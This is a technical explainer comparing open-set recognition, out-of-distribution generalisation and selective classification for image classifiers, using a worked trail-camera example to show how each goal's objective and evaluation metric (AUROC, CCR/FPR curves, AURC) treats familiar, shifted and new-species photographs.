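# Open-set recognition, out-of-distribution generalisation and selective classification: what each optimises and which inputs it covers

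## Three kinds of test input and the terms used for them

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. In use, however, only some inputs resemble the training data. Others show a known class in an unfamiliar setting or belong to a class not on the list.

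Three areas of research address this mixture. Open-set recognition involves classifying inputs from known classes and flagging those from new ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation aims at correct answers on inputs from known classes that look different from the training data, without ever abstaining. Selective classification involves withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. Researchers in the three areas use many of the same methods, but they give different meanings to some of the same terms.

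### From features to an answer, or to none

A neural-network classifier works in stages. Its earlier layers turn the input into a set of numbers, the features, which capture such things as texture and outline. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit. For K classes the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

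$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an animal classifier has three classes and computes a logit of 4 for deer, 2 for fox and 1 for badger. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the softmax probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier predicts deer.

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, so the network also classifies a photograph of a wolf as a deer, fox or badger. Bendale and Boult (2016) attribute a well-known weakness of deep networks to this forced choice. People can easily generate images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, even though no human would put them in that class. Softmax also discards information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1.

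Engineers add a confidence score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$ so that the system can decline to answer. It accepts input $x$ when $s(x) > \gamma$ and abstains otherwise. One simple score is the largest softmax probability. According to the history in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed it for selective prediction with deep networks in 2017. With this score, the classifier above answers "deer" at a threshold of 0.8 but abstains at 0.9.

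The threshold $\gamma$ usually comes from a trial run. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, describe running the finished classifier on a small labelled calibration set, recording each input's score and whether the prediction was right, and then picking the $\gamma$ that meets a target for how many inputs the system answers or how many of its answers are wrong. They also warn against reading the score as a probability of being correct, since softmax outputs are often poor approximations of the true class probabilities.

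### A familiar site, a new site, a new species

Ecologists leave heat- or motion-activated cameras in the wild and use classifiers to sort the photographs by species. In this example, a classifier trained on photographs from one group of cameras sorts 1,000 new photographs. The counts are invented.

Of these, 700 show species on the list and come from the same cameras under the same conditions. They are called in-distribution inputs because they follow the same distribution as the training data. Another 200 also show listed species but come from a new site with different vegetation and light. These are called covariate-shifted inputs, since "covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The last 100 show a species that was absent from training and are called new-class inputs.

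The first two kinds have been measured at scale. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. One of them contains trail-camera photographs with 182 species labels, and its training and test photographs come from separate sets of cameras. For a version of that dataset, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 129,809 training photographs from 243 cameras, 8,154 in-distribution test photographs from the same cameras, and 42,791 photographs from 48 others. In the field, the third kind arrives along with the second. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy in a new region sometimes collapses because of changed backgrounds and previously unseen species.

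Conditions can change even when the cameras stay the same. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 fixed cameras over time and found that both the backgrounds and the mix of species shifted markedly from one interval to the next. Even BioCLIP 2, a large modern model that can tell apart more than 800,000 species, had an accuracy of only 50% to 80% at 162 of the cameras without site-specific training, though it exceeded 90% at another 161. In these main experiments the model also received a list of the species expected at each camera, which excluded new classes from the test. An animal missing from such a list would get a wrong name even if the model had been trained on its species, so what counts as new in practice depends on both the list and the training data.

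Liang and colleagues call mistakes on in-distribution inputs type A errors, mistakes on new-class inputs type B errors and mistakes on covariate-shifted inputs type C errors. Only type B errors are inevitable for a classifier that always answers, because every label it can give to a new species is wrong. It will still label many covariate-shifted photographs correctly.

Suppose that the classifier, made to answer all 1,000 times, is right on 665 of the 700 familiar photographs and on 140 of the 200 from the new site. It then makes 35 type A errors, 60 type C errors and 100 type B errors, 195 in all. Now add a threshold, with these results:

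| Kind of input | Photographs | Wrong if all get an answer | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (type A errors) | 700 | 35 | 640 | 12 |
| Covariate-shifted (type C errors) | 200 | 60 | 130 | 18 |
| New-class (type B errors) | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 800 | 60 |

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the effect of the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system makes a prediction, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, here 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. Without the threshold, coverage was 100% and the risk was the ordinary error rate, 19.5%.

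In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the prediction, let $g(x)$ equal 1 when the system accepts $x$ and 0 when it abstains, and let the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ equal 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the inputs. Dividing by $\phi$ turns "wrong and accepted, as a share of everything" (6%) into "wrong, as a share of what the system accepted" (7.5%). *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) writes the same risk as the average loss given acceptance, a form that also suits forecasts, where a prediction can be wrong by more or less.

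Coverage and selective risk depend on which inputs they are averaged over. Classical work used the training distribution. On the 700 familiar photographs alone, the example system has a coverage of about 91% and a selective risk of about 1.9%. Liang and colleagues keep the two formulas but average over the deployment distribution, which includes new classes. The same system with the same threshold then has four times the selective risk. The system also loses correct answers by abstaining, as it would have correctly labelled 65 of the 200 photographs it declined. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these answers but let more errors through.

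### Two axes of change

New sites and new species are changes of different sorts, and one photograph can bring both. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, make the separation explicit with a model of how images arise. A hidden variable $z$ generates the image $x$ and also its attributes $y^i$, such as colour, texture or the shape of a beak:

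$$z \sim p(z), \qquad y^i \sim p(y^i \mid z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z)$$

Semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the class label, while covariate attributes, $Y_C$, can vary without changing it. Semantic shift means $p_{test}(Y_S) \neq p_{train}(Y_S)$, and covariate shift means $p_{test}(Y_C) \neq p_{train}(Y_C)$. For a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. In trail-camera images, antlers would be a semantic attribute and snow on the ground a covariate one.

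An input's class can be known or new, and its appearance can be familiar or changed, which gives four combinations. These reduce to three kinds of input because "new-class input" covers a new species at either an old camera or a new one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has no correct answer in either case. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which concerns models that keep adjusting themselves during use, has separate terms for the two combinations with changed appearance, which occur at a new site. It uses csID for a known class and csOOD for a new class.

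The distinction also appears inside networks. Wang and colleagues took a small network trained on four classes of the CIFAR-10 image set and gave it images from the other six. Activity in its early layers was similar to that for familiar images and diverged only in later layers. Some images from entirely different datasets, such as photographs of house numbers, produced different activity even in the early layers. This makes one common test hard to interpret. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, has to detect images from the scene collection Places. These differ from the training images in both content and style, so a good detection score does not show which difference the detector picked up.

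Read literally, the inequality for $Y_S$ also holds when foxes merely become more common, although the surrounding text is about new categories. Which attributes count as semantic also depends on the label list. For example, an unfamiliar species of deer is a new class for a classifier that sorts by species, but only an odd-looking deer for one whose label is "deer". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no single framing of distribution shift is best.

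### What "label shift" and "out-of-distribution" mean to whom

In statistics, label shift means that the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier. In the training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, but by January the classifier is predicting it for 5%. Their method estimates the ratio $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$ of each class's new frequency to its old one. This ratio has no finite value for a class that was absent from training, where $p(y) = 0$, so they assume that the training data contain examples of every class, which excludes new classes from their version of label shift.

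Liang and colleagues use the term in the opposite sense, calling samples "label-shifted" exactly when their true label is not on the list. For new classes, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use "semantic (label) shift" in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use "concept/semantic shift" in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Yang and colleagues formally define the shift as a change in $P(Y)$ and note that $P(X)$ then changes too, while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, with or without a change in $P(X)$. Wang and colleagues, before introducing their hidden-variable model, give a formula that holds $P(X)$ fixed, a condition that photographs of a new species would hardly ever meet.

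Usage has not settled since. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) still uses label shift in the statistical sense and counts it as a form of OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the statistical definition but classifies it as semantic shift. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced a formal problem, "open set label shift", that combines the two meanings. In this problem, class frequencies may change arbitrarily and one new class may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class must stay the same.

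Most new camera sites don't meet that last condition, or the strict definition of covariate shift, under which $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. Koh and colleagues list relative animal frequencies among the things that differ between cameras. If foxes are rare at the old sites and common at the new one, the same blurred reddish shape is more likely to be a fox at the new site, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. "Covariate-shifted input" is therefore best read more loosely, as input of a known class from a changed source.

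"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is even more ambiguous. In the generalisation literature it covers any mismatch between training and test data; *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines the problem as $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$. Yang and colleagues observe that papers in that field mostly keep the classes and change the appearance of the inputs. Most papers on OOD detection, which separates in-distribution inputs from all others, use the term to mean new classes. A claim of "better OOD performance" may therefore refer to the 200 photographs from the new site or the 100 of the new species. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose four narrower terms: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

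In principle, it is easy to tell when an image belongs to a new class. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a dinosaur, which is outside CIFAR-10 because none of the dataset's ten classes is dinosaurs. But the paper finds no natural point at which a gradually degraded image becomes OOD, and it considers calling a set of images OOD once the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. Whether images count as OOD would then depend on how often a particular model fails on them. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and describes a similar shift in the field, from detecting new classes towards detecting failures of any origin.

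### Where the traditions began

Abstention is the oldest of the three ideas. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow, in 1970, with the first model that penalises rejecting an input as well as misclassifying it. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers only when the probability of its most likely class is high enough. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed how much coverage a system must give up to reach a given accuracy, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks in 2017.

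Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition in 2013, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They objected that nearly all experiments in computer vision had been "closed set", with every test class known at training time, and they required a classifier to answer either with a known class or with "unknown". Their definition adds a penalty, called open space risk, for assigning known classes to regions far from any training example. Yang and colleagues date the name "OOD detection" to 2017.

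Work on generalising to new domains started in medicine. According to the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021), Blanchard and colleagues formalised the problem for flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells in which experts had to sort each patient's data by hand. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) named the field and defined it by the restriction that test data come from domains unavailable during training. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) introduced trail cameras to this work. It trained systems at a handful of locations, tested them at others and found that they generalised poorly, especially the classifiers. According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier proposals for automatic labelling had used the same camera locations for training and testing.

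## Deciding which goal a system should be given

The aim of each of the three traditions can be expressed as a quantity to minimise, but the quantities cover different inputs and treat abstention differently. Consider the same 1,000 trail-camera photographs with a weaker classifier than before. If it always answers, it mislabels 70 of the 700 familiar photographs, 60 of the 200 from the new site and all 100 of the new species, for which it has no correct label.

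### What each goal minimises

Open-set recognition adds a penalty for overreach to the ordinary training error. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, write Scheirer and colleagues' definition as

$$\min_{h}\ \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(h) + \lambda_r R_{\varepsilon}(h(V)) \right\}, \qquad R_{\mathcal{O}}(h) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} h(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} h(x)\,dx}$$

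Here $h(x)$ is 1 if the classifier assigns $x$ to a known class and 0 otherwise, $R_\varepsilon$ is the error on the training data $V$, and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two terms. The open space $\mathcal{O}$ is the part of the input space $S_o$ that lies far from any training example. $R_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the share of the region assigned to known classes that lies in open space. The calculation uses no photographs of new species, so it suits a developer who has none. But Geng and colleagues call the formula a qualitative description, because it is hard to quantify the risk from classes about which nothing is known.

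A later version counts errors on inputs instead of measuring territory. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, put all new classes under one extra label, "unknown", and minimise

$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,R_k + \alpha\,R_u$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on inputs from known classes, $R_u$ is the average loss on new-class inputs, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the new classes. If $\alpha$ equals the true share of new-class inputs, $R^\alpha$ is the ordinary error rate of a classifier with one more class. Leave out the new site, and one in eight of the remaining 800 photographs shows the new species. A classifier that never says "unknown" then has a risk of $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.10 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 1$, or 21.25%. Perfect flagging would bring it down to 8.75%.

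In open-set recognition, "unknown" is an answer and can be wrong. If fox is one of the classes the system was trained on, labelling a photograph of a fox "unknown" counts as an error, even if the classifier would otherwise have called it a badger. In selective classification, abstaining on the same photograph would avoid an error.

OOD generalisation has no such option. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the problem with cows and camels. If most of the training pictures show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts, a network can do well by learning the landscape, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. They call each set of conditions an environment $e$ and seek a predictor with a low value of

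$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}$ includes environments that nobody has observed yet, and $R_e(f)$ is the risk of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The predictor gives an output for every input, so the only way to lower the risk is to get more answers right.

Reducing the risk in the worst environment can increase the total number of errors. With the old cameras and the new site as the only environments, the example classifier has risks of 10% and 30%, so the objective, which is the higher of the two, equals 30%. Suppose retraining lowers the risk at the new site to 20% but raises it at the old cameras to 15%. The objective improves to 20%, yet the number of errors on the 900 photographs of known species rises from 130 to 145. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges the related problem that some environments are harder than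 others, and the hardest dominate the maximum. Averaging over environments according to their probability would avoid this, but a developer would need to know those probabilities. Neither version helps if the test environments are unrelated to the training ones.

Selective classification puts a price on silence. In Chow's formulation, as Liang and colleagues give it, a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $\varepsilon$, and the aim is

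$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[1-g(x)]$$

Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only when its chance of being wrong is below $\varepsilon$, the penalty for abstaining. If a photograph has a true probability of 0.84 of showing a deer, answering "deer" has a 0.16 chance of error, so the classifier answers at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but abstains at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A developer who cannot set this penalty can instead minimise selective risk at a required coverage, or maximise coverage at a permitted risk. Selective risk alone is not a usable target, since a system could bring it to zero by answering only one easy photograph out of 1,000.

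Under distribution shift, both averages are taken over the inputs the system receives in use. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) concentrates on covariate shift, which it describes as underexplored in selective classification. It notes that users of models that handle both images and text can adjust a large list of class names to suit the task. Most of the change that remains is then in how the inputs look.

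### Which response counts as correct

The table lists the correct response that each objective implies for each kind of input. A dash marks a combination that the standard objective does not address. The last column describes an OOD detector without the accompanying classifier.

| Kind of input | Open-set recognition | OOD generalisation | Selective classification under shift | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
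| In-distribution | Correct class | Correct class | Answer if the prediction is right, otherwise abstain | Accept, even if the prediction is wrong |
| Covariate-shifted | — | Correct class | Answer if the prediction is right, otherwise abstain | Disputed: accept all or reject all |
| New-class | "Unknown" | — | Abstain | Reject |

Open-set recognition has a dash for a fox at a new site because the theory rarely covers this case. The fox still belongs to a known class, and the usual wording of the goal would have the classifier call it a fox. However, Chaudhari and Wald (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, observe that guarantees for open-set recognition mostly assume a fixed distribution for the known classes. Their own method, CoLOR, keeps its guarantee when that distribution shifts, provided that the new class is separable from the known ones. Scheirer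 and colleagues' formula can even penalise the correct label. If a fox in snow lies far from every training example, it falls in open space, where the formula penalises any known label.

OOD generalisation has a dash for new classes because no listed label would be right. In their survey of OOD detection, Yang and colleagues describe the two research areas, detection and generalisation, as complementary. When an input comes from a new site and shows a new species, they want the model to detect the change of class while staying robust to the change of appearance.

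Researchers disagree most about what an OOD detector should do with covariate-shifted inputs. In the paper that introduced the ImageNet-OOD dataset, Yang and colleagues note that the 2020 evaluation of Generalized ODIN, a detection method, counted all such inputs as out-of-distribution, while later work counted them all as in-distribution. One way to reconcile the two, suggested in the survey of OOD detection, is for a detector to flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". An ordinary image classifier should cope with a new background, so its detector should flag only new classes. For some medical or privacy-sensitive uses, the survey accepts the much more conservative policy of predicting only on inputs that match the training distribution exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that detecting covariate shift could help a driving system at night, when the objects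 are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

Neither policy depends on whether the prediction was right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data may or may not count as an outlier, depending on the definition, but whether the classifier called it an ape is a matter of fact. They argue that methods meant to catch a classifier's failures should be judged on those failures, whereas the usual evaluation of outlier detectors rewards accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong.

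### The same photographs under six policies

The next table applies these goals to the 1,000 photographs. Each row assumes the system achieves its goal perfectly, so the figures are limits rather than forecasts.

| Policy | Predictions made | Errors | Error rate | Correct answers lost by abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 0 |
| Flag exactly the new-class inputs | 900 | 130 | 14.4% | 0 |
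| Reject everything shifted or new | 700 | 70 | 10% | 140 |
| Accept exactly the correct predictions | 770 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Raise accuracy at the new site to 90%, answer everything | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 0 |
| Reach perfect accuracy on known classes, answer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |

Perfectly flagging new species removes 100 errors and leaves 130 errors on known species. Rejecting the new site as well removes another 60 errors but discards 140 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining. If each error has a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of $\varepsilon$, the total penalty is $130 + 100\varepsilon$ for flagging only the new species and $70 + 300\varepsilon$ for rejecting everything unfamiliar. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the classifier's error rate at the new site. Below that value, rejecting the whole site is better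 than answering there every time.

Two of the policies have an error rate of 10%, but one gives 630 correct answers and hands back 300 photographs, while the other gives 900 correct answers and mislabels every photograph of the new species. An error rate quoted without the coverage and the mix of inputs does not distinguish between them.

The ideal selector makes no errors, but building it would require knowing which predictions are right. Real selectors have only a confidence score, which covariate shift makes less informative. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) tested a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, on increasingly corrupted images. As the corruption grew, the network's scores became steadily worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. The scores were also poor at separating known classes from new ones once the known images were corrupted. The 0% in the table is therefore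 hardest to approach for the photographs from the new site.

Better generalisation also helps a selector, because a selector cannot give more correct answers than the classifier produces. If accuracy at the new site rises to 90%, the classifier is right 810 times instead of 770, so an ideal selector can give 40 more answers without making any errors.

### What "widest coverage" includes

Liang and colleagues state that selective classification under shift has the "widest coverage" of the related goals. By coverage they mean the kinds of input a goal takes into account, not the technical sense of the share of inputs answered. The table supports this claim, because selective classification has an agreed response to all three kinds of input, while every other goal has a dash or a dispute for at least one. They also make a good case that OOD detection is a weaker goal if the purpose is reliable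 predictions. Even a perfect detector lets through wrong predictions on familiar inputs, and an imperfect one also rejects familiar inputs that the classifier got right.

The claim applies only to their generalised version. Geng and colleagues classify the traditional reject option as a closed-set method, in which the classifier is trained and tested on known classes and rejects inputs when its confidence is low. A reported success at "selective classification" may therefore come from a test on only the 700 familiar photographs.

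Even the generalised version excludes outliers, which Liang and colleagues define as samples that follow no statistical pattern. They assume that an earlier step has removed these. A trail camera with a failing sensor might produce such images, and someone would have to filter them out before the coverage and risk figures were meaningful. The experiments also cover fewer kinds of input than the framework does. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests included new classes, but the trail-camera test had only familiar and covariate-shifted photographs.

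Liang and colleagues present their framework as the first in selective classification to treat all three sources of error together. Jaeger and colleagues had already come close in 2022. They compared confidence scores from several fields under both covariate and new-class shifts, and they held out 40% of the classes in a trail-camera dataset as new ones. But when they tested new classes, they excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs so that these would not affect the result. Liang and colleagues' framework is therefore new only in counting all the errors in one mixture.

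A more practical limit is that an abstention doesn't show why the system abstained. The ideal selector abstains on 230 photographs, of which 70 are familiar, 60 come from the new site and 100 show the new species. An ecologist looking for new species has to go through all 230 to find the 100 she wants. Labelling every abstention "unknown species" would be wrong for the other 130.

Withholding a prediction does not correct it either. The 60 wrong labels at the new site become 60 missing labels, whereas raising accuracy there to 90% would make 40 of them right. In principle the objective can also reward a better classifier, since Chow's formulation minimises over $f$ as well as $g$. Jaeger and colleagues therefore count both preventing and detecting failures as part of selective classification. But Liang and colleagues change only the score of already trained classifiers, so the predictions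 stay the same.

### Questions that settle the choice

Developers sometimes have to choose between goals because training for one can make a system worse at another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, a technique that trains the network to be maximally uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class tests, but it reduced accuracy on familiar images, and on covariate-shifted images it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose deliberately between generalisation and detection. The result covers one technique and one small network, so it does not prove that the goals always conflict, but it is reason for developers who add a detection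 technique to recheck accuracy on shifted inputs.

Selective classification makes most sense when a human is available to take the deferred cases. Liang and colleagues describe a medical system that passes uncertain patients to doctors and diagnoses the rest. Deferral also has a theoretical justification. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), hardness results imply that no method can guarantee good performance under arbitrary shift if it must act in every case and can assume nothing about the problem's structure. Abstention offers a way around this limit. The paper applies the idea to systems that imitate an expert through a sequence of actions, where abstaining means handing control back to the expert.

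How many photographs the ecologists can check matters as much as whether anyone can check them. If they can check only 100 in every 1,000, the system has to answer the other 900. Only 770 of its predictions are correct, so at least 130 of those answers will be wrong, whatever score it uses to choose photographs for review. Flagging exactly the new species reaches that limit, so an ideal selector would have no lower error rate at this coverage. It would do better only if the team could check more photographs, and with 230 checks it could in principle eliminate the errors.

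**Must the system identify new classes as new?** A wildlife agency watching for an invasive species needs a system that reports the species as new rather than abstaining without explanation. This requires open-set recognition or a separate detector of new classes. A low confidence score is a poor substitute, because the system may only be unsure which known class to choose. Li and colleagues found high uncertainty on ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, although these came from the training distribution. Using features instead of probabilities does not always help. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a score based on distance from the training features did barely better than chance at recognising dogs as new, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

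Under Fang and colleagues' definition, a classifier would label two new species "unknown" and would not have to tell them apart. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) treats that label as temporary. In open-world recognition, the system then learns the new classes and adds them to its list. A team that wants this needs people to label the flagged photographs and a process for updating the classifier.

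OOD generalisation is the natural goal when a system must always answer and new classes are rare. Some systems have nobody to defer to, and for others a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one. Li and colleagues mention noisy images, scans from different hospitals, and a change from handwritten to typed digits as cases in which users would rather have a correct answer than a warning that the input looks different. But if 10% of the photographs show a new species, the error rate can't fall below 10%, however well the classifier copes with new sites. Reducing it further requires a longer list of classes or permission to say "unknown".

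The right goal for a system may change from one day to the next. Zhu and Zhang describe a car that needs to catch ordinary mistakes on a sunny day, mistakes caused by degraded images in bad weather, and unfamiliar animals once it reaches the countryside. They object to retraining the whole network for one of these conditions, because the car could not return to its standard mode afterwards. If a system must both name new species and warn when it is unsure about known ones, a single penalty for abstaining may not suit both kinds of error.

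## Measuring success at each goal

Most of the usual measures for these goals leave out at least one of the three kinds of photograph, so a system can do well on the standard test for its goal and badly on the photographs that the test omits.

| Goal | Usual measure | Inputs in the test | Does the predicted class count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | AUROC; false positive rate at 95% true positives | In-distribution and OOD, usually new-class | No |
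| Open-set recognition | Open-set classification rate curve | In-distribution and new-class | Yes, for known classes |
| OOD generalisation | Average and worst-domain accuracy | Covariate-shifted, often beside in-distribution | Yes |
| Selective classification | Risk-coverage curve and its area, AURC | In-distribution only in classical work; all three kinds in the generalised version | Yes |

### Separating new classes from known ones

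A detector gives each input a score, and researchers usually summarise its performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, with one point per threshold. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Another measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

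Neither measure uses the predicted class. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC does not measure how well the classifier performs on the known classes. If the trail-camera classifier labelled every fox a badger and every badger a fox but kept the same scores, its AUROC would not change.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed a curve that covers both tasks, the open-set classification rate curve. For each threshold $\theta$ it plots a correct classification rate (CCR) against a false positive rate (FPR). *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) gives formulas equivalent to these:

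$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known-class inputs accepted with the right class}}{\text{all known-class inputs}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{new-class inputs accepted}}{\text{all new-class inputs}}$$

The first example system accepted 640 of the 700 familiar photographs, 12 of them with a wrong label, and 30 of the 100 photographs of the new species. Its CCR is therefore 628/700, or 89.7%, and its FPR is 30%. Without a threshold, its CCR is 95% and its FPR is 100%. The standard test does not include the 200 photographs from the new site. The CCR for those photographs alone would be 112/200, or 56%.

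Dhamija and colleagues showed why the low end of the curve matters. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and then gave it characters from the Devanagari script. Most of these characters received a high softmax probability for some digit, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also have rejected most of the real digits. Because most applications can tolerate very few false positives, researchers typically draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale, according to *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024). The same paper reports that with some methods, so many scores equal 1 to within the computer's precision that no threshold gives a low FPR. The curve then stops short, and nobody can compute the area under it.

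*GHOST* (2025) raises another objection to that area, which combines all thresholds even though a working system uses only one. The paper therefore also reports the FPR where the CCR is 95% of the accuracy without a threshold. In the example, that is a CCR of 90.25%, which needs a slightly more lenient threshold than the one in use. The CCR also depends on how many test inputs each known class has. If deer make up most of the familiar photographs, a system can fail on every badger and still have a high CCR.

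### Accuracy across sites

OOD generalisation is simpler to measure because the system answers every time. Jaeger and colleagues describe accuracy as the primary measure in research on preventing errors under shift. When the test data come from several domains, such as camera sites, researchers can average accuracy over all inputs, average it over the domains, or report the lowest accuracy in any domain (worst-domain accuracy). Worst-domain accuracy corresponds to the minimax objective described earlier.

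The choice can determine whether a change counts as progress. The retraining considered earlier lowered accuracy at the old cameras from 90% to 85% and raised it at the new site from 70% to 80%.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 900 photographs of known species | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Average of the two domains | 80% | 82.5% |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 70% | 80% |

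Two of the measures improve and one gets worse. None of them includes the 100 photographs of the new species. Worst-domain accuracy is the least stable of the three when there are dozens of sites, because the lowest figure may come from a camera with few photographs, where chance affects accuracy most.

### Risk at every level of coverage

A selective classifier's coverage and selective risk depend on its threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies, and a lower curve is better. At full coverage, the classifier answers every input, so its selective risk is the ordinary error rate.

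The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. To compute it for $n$ test inputs, a tester sorts them from the highest confidence score to the lowest and takes

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{k}$$

Suppose a classifier labels five photographs and gets two wrong. If the wrong ones rank third and fifth by confidence, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.197. No confidence score could bring the AURC to zero, because the average includes the risk when the system accepts all five photographs. Ranking the two errors last gives the lowest possible AURC, 0.130.

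*Know When to Abstain*, whose authors are Heng and Soh, also uses a normalised version, to compare selectors across classifiers with different accuracies. In *Know When to Abstain* the formula is

$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{R - \mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

where $\mathrm{AURC}^*$ is the best possible value and $R$ is the error rate at full coverage. Zero means a perfect order, and a random order gives 1 on average. Liang and colleagues use "normalized AURC-$\alpha$" for something else, the average risk over coverages from zero to $\alpha$. They report it for $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 0.5 as well as 1, since users in high-stakes settings often care more about low risk than high coverage.

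In the next table, one of the two errors moves up the ranking while the other stays last. Each ranking runs from most to least confident, with R for a right prediction and W for a wrong one.

| Order | AURC | NAURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R R W W | 0.130 | 0 | 0.12 |
| R R W R W | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| R W R R W | 0.297 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
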